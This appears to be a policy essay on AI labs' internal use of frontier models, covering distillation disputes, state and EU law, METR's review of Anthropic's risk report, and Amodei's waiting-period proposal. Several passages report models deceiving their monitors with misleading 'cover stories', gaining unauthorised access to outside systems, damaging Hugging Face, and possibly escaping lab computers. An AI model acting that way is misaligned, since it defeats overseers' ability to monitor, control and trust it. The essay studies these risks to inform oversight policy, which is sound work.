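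The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 had come out only 13 weeks before the advisory, with classifiers meant to detect distillation. If they are right, a determined rival can use a new model to train its own within a few months, despite such defences.

Charging more wouldn't stop it. At Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview, a billion tokens of output would cost $125,000, a tiny sum for a company developing a frontier model.

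The agencies didn't publish the evidence behind these claims, as Chen and Li (2026) complain in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. This discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the details, though it doesn't disprove the main accusation.

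China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) points out that the foreign ministry hadn't answered any of the allegations about particular companies.

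Public evidence for the general practice is stronger. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for limited access to chips. How much this helps is less certain. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

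Withholding a model is the surest defence against distillation, since rivals can't train on text they never see. But it deprives every honest customer of the model to stop a few dishonest ones. The US agencies recommended a less drastic measure, to "subtly alter responses" to people suspected of distillation. This is close to what Anthropic had apologised for three months earlier, and it has the same weakness, that an honest customer who looks suspicious would get worse answers without knowing why.

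### Whether to keep future models inside

By November, some people at the labs wanted to withhold models for a different reason, safety. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said the companies were struggling to make their unreleased models, which were far more powerful than the public ones, safe enough to release. Some people wanted future frontier models to stay inside the labs for good, and others questioned whether to train new ones at all. Under one proposal, the companies would keep the models internal and give outsiders some of the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics.

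The sources were anonymous, and Axios couldn't measure how many employees agreed with them. The sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow time for more security. Neither company ruled out keeping a model in-house permanently in its reply.

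Anthropic is right that withholding a model stops a criminal from buying help with a cyberattack but doesn't stop an agent from misbehaving on the lab's own computers or breaking out of them. OpenAI hadn't intended to release the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. If staff believe that a model will deceive the people who monitor it, using it for AI research may be riskier than selling a restricted version to accountants. Keeping it inside the lab would reduce the danger of criminal misuse, but the model could still misbehave, and fewer outsiders would be watching.

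### The pressure to sell

Rivals are the most immediate reason not to withhold a model for long. If two labs have similar models and only one sells, the seller gets the revenue and the other gains almost no lead, as in the second row of the table. Cheaper models add to the pressure. Chan reports that Kimi K3 and other Chinese models have been gaining users in the US, where some people see them as more efficient and affordable. According to Chen and Li, Chinese models had more weekly usage than American ones for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but its users can easily change models.

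The labs have also committed to spending large sums. Fortune reported that Anthropic's November filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Covering them would take 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A research lead can't help Anthropic pay for them unless the company eventually turns it into something it can sell.

Public shareholders probably also push labs to launch quickly. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic has since gone public. Its investors will see a missing $2.3 billion in the quarterly accounts, but they would have to take the company's word for 1.2 months of extra lead. They might still accept the loss if they thought a release could lead to a lawsuit or another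 government ban.

These pressures make it unlikely that labs will soon stop selling strong models. They are more likely to keep selling a model somewhat weaker than the best one they use, with the most dangerous or commercially sensitive abilities restricted, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Withholding a model entirely could become more attractive if it sped up research so much that even a short head start was worth billions, or if a lab could earn more for its shareholders from what the model produces, such as medicines or chip designs, than from selling access to it.

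## What can take the place of an outside customer's judgement?

Customers of ordinary products run into failures, are independent of the seller and can refuse to pay. If labs keep their strongest models for themselves, somebody else has to fill this role. Regulators, outside evaluators and published safety policies can each replace part of it. The power to refuse is the hardest part to replace, because a lab rarely needs anyone's permission to use its own model.

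### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, have nearly identical rules on internal use. Kwon and Casper compared them with the EU's AI Act as the laws stood in January 2026. SB 53 has since inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

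Under both state laws, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter.

The public learns less, because both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A lab therefore has to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but not when its staff start using one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed internal models from its rules on publishing risk assessments. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

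The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes internal use in the EU. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. Labs that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life.

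| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators receive about internal models | Confidential quarterly summaries | Confidential quarterly summaries | Mainly a high-level description of the lab's procedures |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | The code requires reports of serious incidents, even for unreleased models |
| Who decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure or assessment | The lab | The lab | The lab |

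Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, a lab has to submit a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when it places the model on the market.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws. The laws are unclear about which internal uses they cover, they check models at fixed points although the models keep changing, and they leave most of the information with the lab.

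Neither state defines "extensive" internal use. A lab could give a model to 50 researchers for a month and call this testing, even if they had come to rely on the model. Lawmakers could instead base the rules on whether the company depends on the model's work, or whether the model has access to sensitive systems, but regulators would struggle to verify either. They could more easily enforce rules that apply once a lab has used a set amount of computing power to run a model. But a thousand agents writing harmless tests would reach that amount sooner than one agent with access to the lab's security keys.

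Fixed checks suit a product that stays the same between versions. If reports are due every 13 weeks, a six-week period of internal use like Mythos Preview's that starts on a random day has a 54% chance of falling entirely between two reports. A lab may also make many changes that each seem too small to report. If 60 changes each make a model 1% better at navigating the company's systems, together they make it about 82% better.

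The information gap may be the hardest to close, because a regulator has to know that a model exists before it can ask about it. A federal bill from 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which developer to ask. New York requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not the models they use.

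Regulators also receive summaries instead of the underlying test results. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants, by contrast, have on-site government inspectors who can see monitoring data in real time.

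SB 53's defenders can reply that the law is partly meant to find out what stricter rules should require. Singer and colleagues argue that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence and gives government bodies a role in checking it. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, but the people who could provide it are in demand elsewhere. One contributor to the report has since joined the California emergency office that receives the labs' summaries, while another has joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

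### Reports when internal use begins

Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that whenever a lab starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a risk report arguing that this use is safe. For Mythos Preview, the report would have been due six weeks before the announcement.

They also designed a single report format for California, New York and the EU, so a lab wouldn't have to write three reports. The report could usually focus on the lab's most capable or most dangerous internal model. Details about insider threats, such as employees who might misuse a model, would go mainly to regulators.

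This proposal would solve much of the timing problem, but the lab would still decide which models are "substantially" more capable and write the report itself. A regulator would see the lab's reasoning earlier but couldn't tell whether the lab had left something out.

Anthropic already publishes reports of this kind. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the models the company had released by the summer of 2025. It put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers unreleased models and describes how the company reviews models before internal use and monitors them afterwards.

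The August report also argues that the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers most plausible are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use, which customers never see, than through outside use.

### METR's review

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

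The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much damage gets weaker each time the model improves, and by METR's own estimate, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. An argument based on good safeguards could still hold for a stronger model if the safeguards kept up.

The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. So Anthropic could have reached the right conclusion in July and might reach the same conclusion later, after it had stopped being true.

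METR knew more than any customer could because it had read Anthropic's private version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's document, so METR couldn't look for faults that Anthropic had missed or omitted. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions before publication.

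Evaluators can still affect what a lab does. METR criticised part of Anthropic's February risk report, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version. An outside review can also help a lab find its own mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems missed some records. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering records for METR, and found another incident in the missing records.

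For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from agents they used internally. In October, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents.

### Whether evaluators are independent

Evaluators depend on the labs for access, which could make them reluctant to criticise. A lab can deny a critical evaluator access to its next model, whereas a customer who complains can usually still buy the product.

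Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally have a conflict of interest in auditing it.

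These ties are a good reason not to rely on METR alone, but they don't make its findings worthless. METR called Anthropic's main argument far from adequate, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. METR's lack of authority is a stronger objection, because Anthropic could legally keep using the same models in the same way after METR published that criticism.

Even completely independent evaluators could have the same problem, because there is no agreed way to measure the danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people have started talking about "auditing" too early. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

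Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wants labs to publish the evidence behind their claims so that other researchers can improve the methods. This conflicts with the labs' wish to protect their secrets.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's acceleration assessment to protect trade secrets, and lawmakers have accepted similar concerns. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

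Labs can share secrets with an inspector without giving them to competitors. Kwon and Casper cite banking, nuclear power and medicine as industries where regulators check confidential information. These inspections require secure facilities and expert staff, and a leak remains possible, but protecting trade secrets isn't a good reason to keep all inspectors out.

A drawback of confidential inspection is that the public has to trust the inspector's judgement. METR reduced this problem by keeping the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, so readers at least knew when they were relying on METR's judgement.

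Some of the other burdens may be smaller than they look. A lab that plans to release a model has to assess its risks anyway, so a rule on internal use mostly makes the lab do that work earlier. The lab would have to repeat some of the work if the model changed a lot before release. It would also have to assess models it never released, which it might not otherwise have done.

### What labs volunteer

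In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies how they managed internal use of their models. One company required the same risk management for internal and outside use, while another had no formal requirements for internal use. The companies also differed on whether outside safety tests had to finish before most staff could use a model.

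The survey included questions about specific safeguards, such as keeping records of all internal use for at least 30 days, or giving staff access to a helpful-only model only temporarily and when their research requires it. These questions are useful because an evaluator could check the answers. Other replies were too vague to check, including one company's "nuanced rigorous approach to safeguards".

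OpenAI's safety policy required extra safeguards during the development of any model at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company released it. OpenAI had no such model at the time, but it followed this policy in 2026 when it restricted its staff's use of Astra.

In principle, customers could use these answers to choose a lab. A bank might refuse to buy from a lab that kept no records of internal use. But the refusal would mostly protect other people, and the bank would have to give up a product it liked because of a different model that it couldn't buy. Few customers are likely to do that unless they expect a lab's internal failures to harm them too.

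### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed giving outsiders the power to refuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for legislation based on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, gives the details:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as at release
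- **Mandatory testing** by the government or licensed outside testers, with the power to block both releases and internal training
- **Embedded evaluators** who work inside the lab with much the same access as employees
- **A waiting period** before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one
- **Capability thresholds** that stop a lab training or deploying a stronger model without matching improvements in safety and security

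Embedded evaluators would see far more than someone who reads a report, because they could follow a model through training and ordinary work. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. Gyges objects that a supervisor's authority comes from the government, whereas Anthropic can end its voluntary arrangement with METR. The proposed law could fix this by guaranteeing evaluators access and giving testers the power to block a model. Without that power, an embedded evaluator, much like a safety researcher on the lab's staff, could see a problem but couldn't make the lab stop.

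Other companies support the general direction. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The labs had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws.

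### How much a waiting period slows research

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a new model makes research *m* times as fast as the old one, and the lab has to keep using the old one for *w* days. The next model then arrives later by:

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*m*)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
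| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The more a new model would speed up research, the more the wait slows the lab, but these are also the models that outsiders most need time to examine. The wait also sets a minimum time between generations. If AI could build its own successor almost instantly, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait would allow four.

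Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between this wait and Amodei's recommendation to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughably small and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström's hypothetical example, self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude, so 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while 90-day waits could add almost 18 months.

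Häggström is right that 14 days is very short, though it is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic spent reviewing Mythos Preview. A lab that adopted a longer wait alone would be at a disadvantage. By Amodei's account, the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that delayed every model by three weeks could soon lose its lead. A law requiring the wait would remove this disadvantage among American labs, but not against Chinese labs, which Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind. If Chinese labs kept the same pace and didn't wait, a delay of 21 days per model would eliminate a six-month lead after about nine models.

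The wait also depends on definitions that the lab controls. Anthropic's promise covers research aimed at making future models more capable, but staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. An agent that repairs a computing cluster may help with both kinds of work. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier enough for the promise to apply. Kwon and Casper found the same problems of scope in the state laws. An embedded evaluator could help by checking what staff use the model for.

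A waiting period doesn't give outside customers a chance to judge a model. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. After the 14-day waiting period, it can use a new model to build the next one while the public still has no access.

### Who can afford the rules, and who writes them

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses are adopting.

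Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate, while a start-up with $200 million in revenue would pay 25%. But Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small custom models would be exempt. The costs would be a real problem for a start-up trying to build a frontier model, though the government could reduce them by paying for evaluators or basing fees on revenue. The waiting period would help smaller rivals in one respect, by delaying the leading lab's use of its best model and giving them time to catch up.

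Exempting small developers has a drawback too. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of safeguards.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is calling for a slower race while winning it. Amodei may be sincere and still prefer rules that Anthropic finds easy to follow.

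An earlier proposal from Anthropic gives some reason for caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the proposal, a leaked draft bill that would have overridden so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". In November, however, Amodei said that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. The difference matters for internal use because a weak federal law that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act could end the quarterly reports that regulators have just started to receive.
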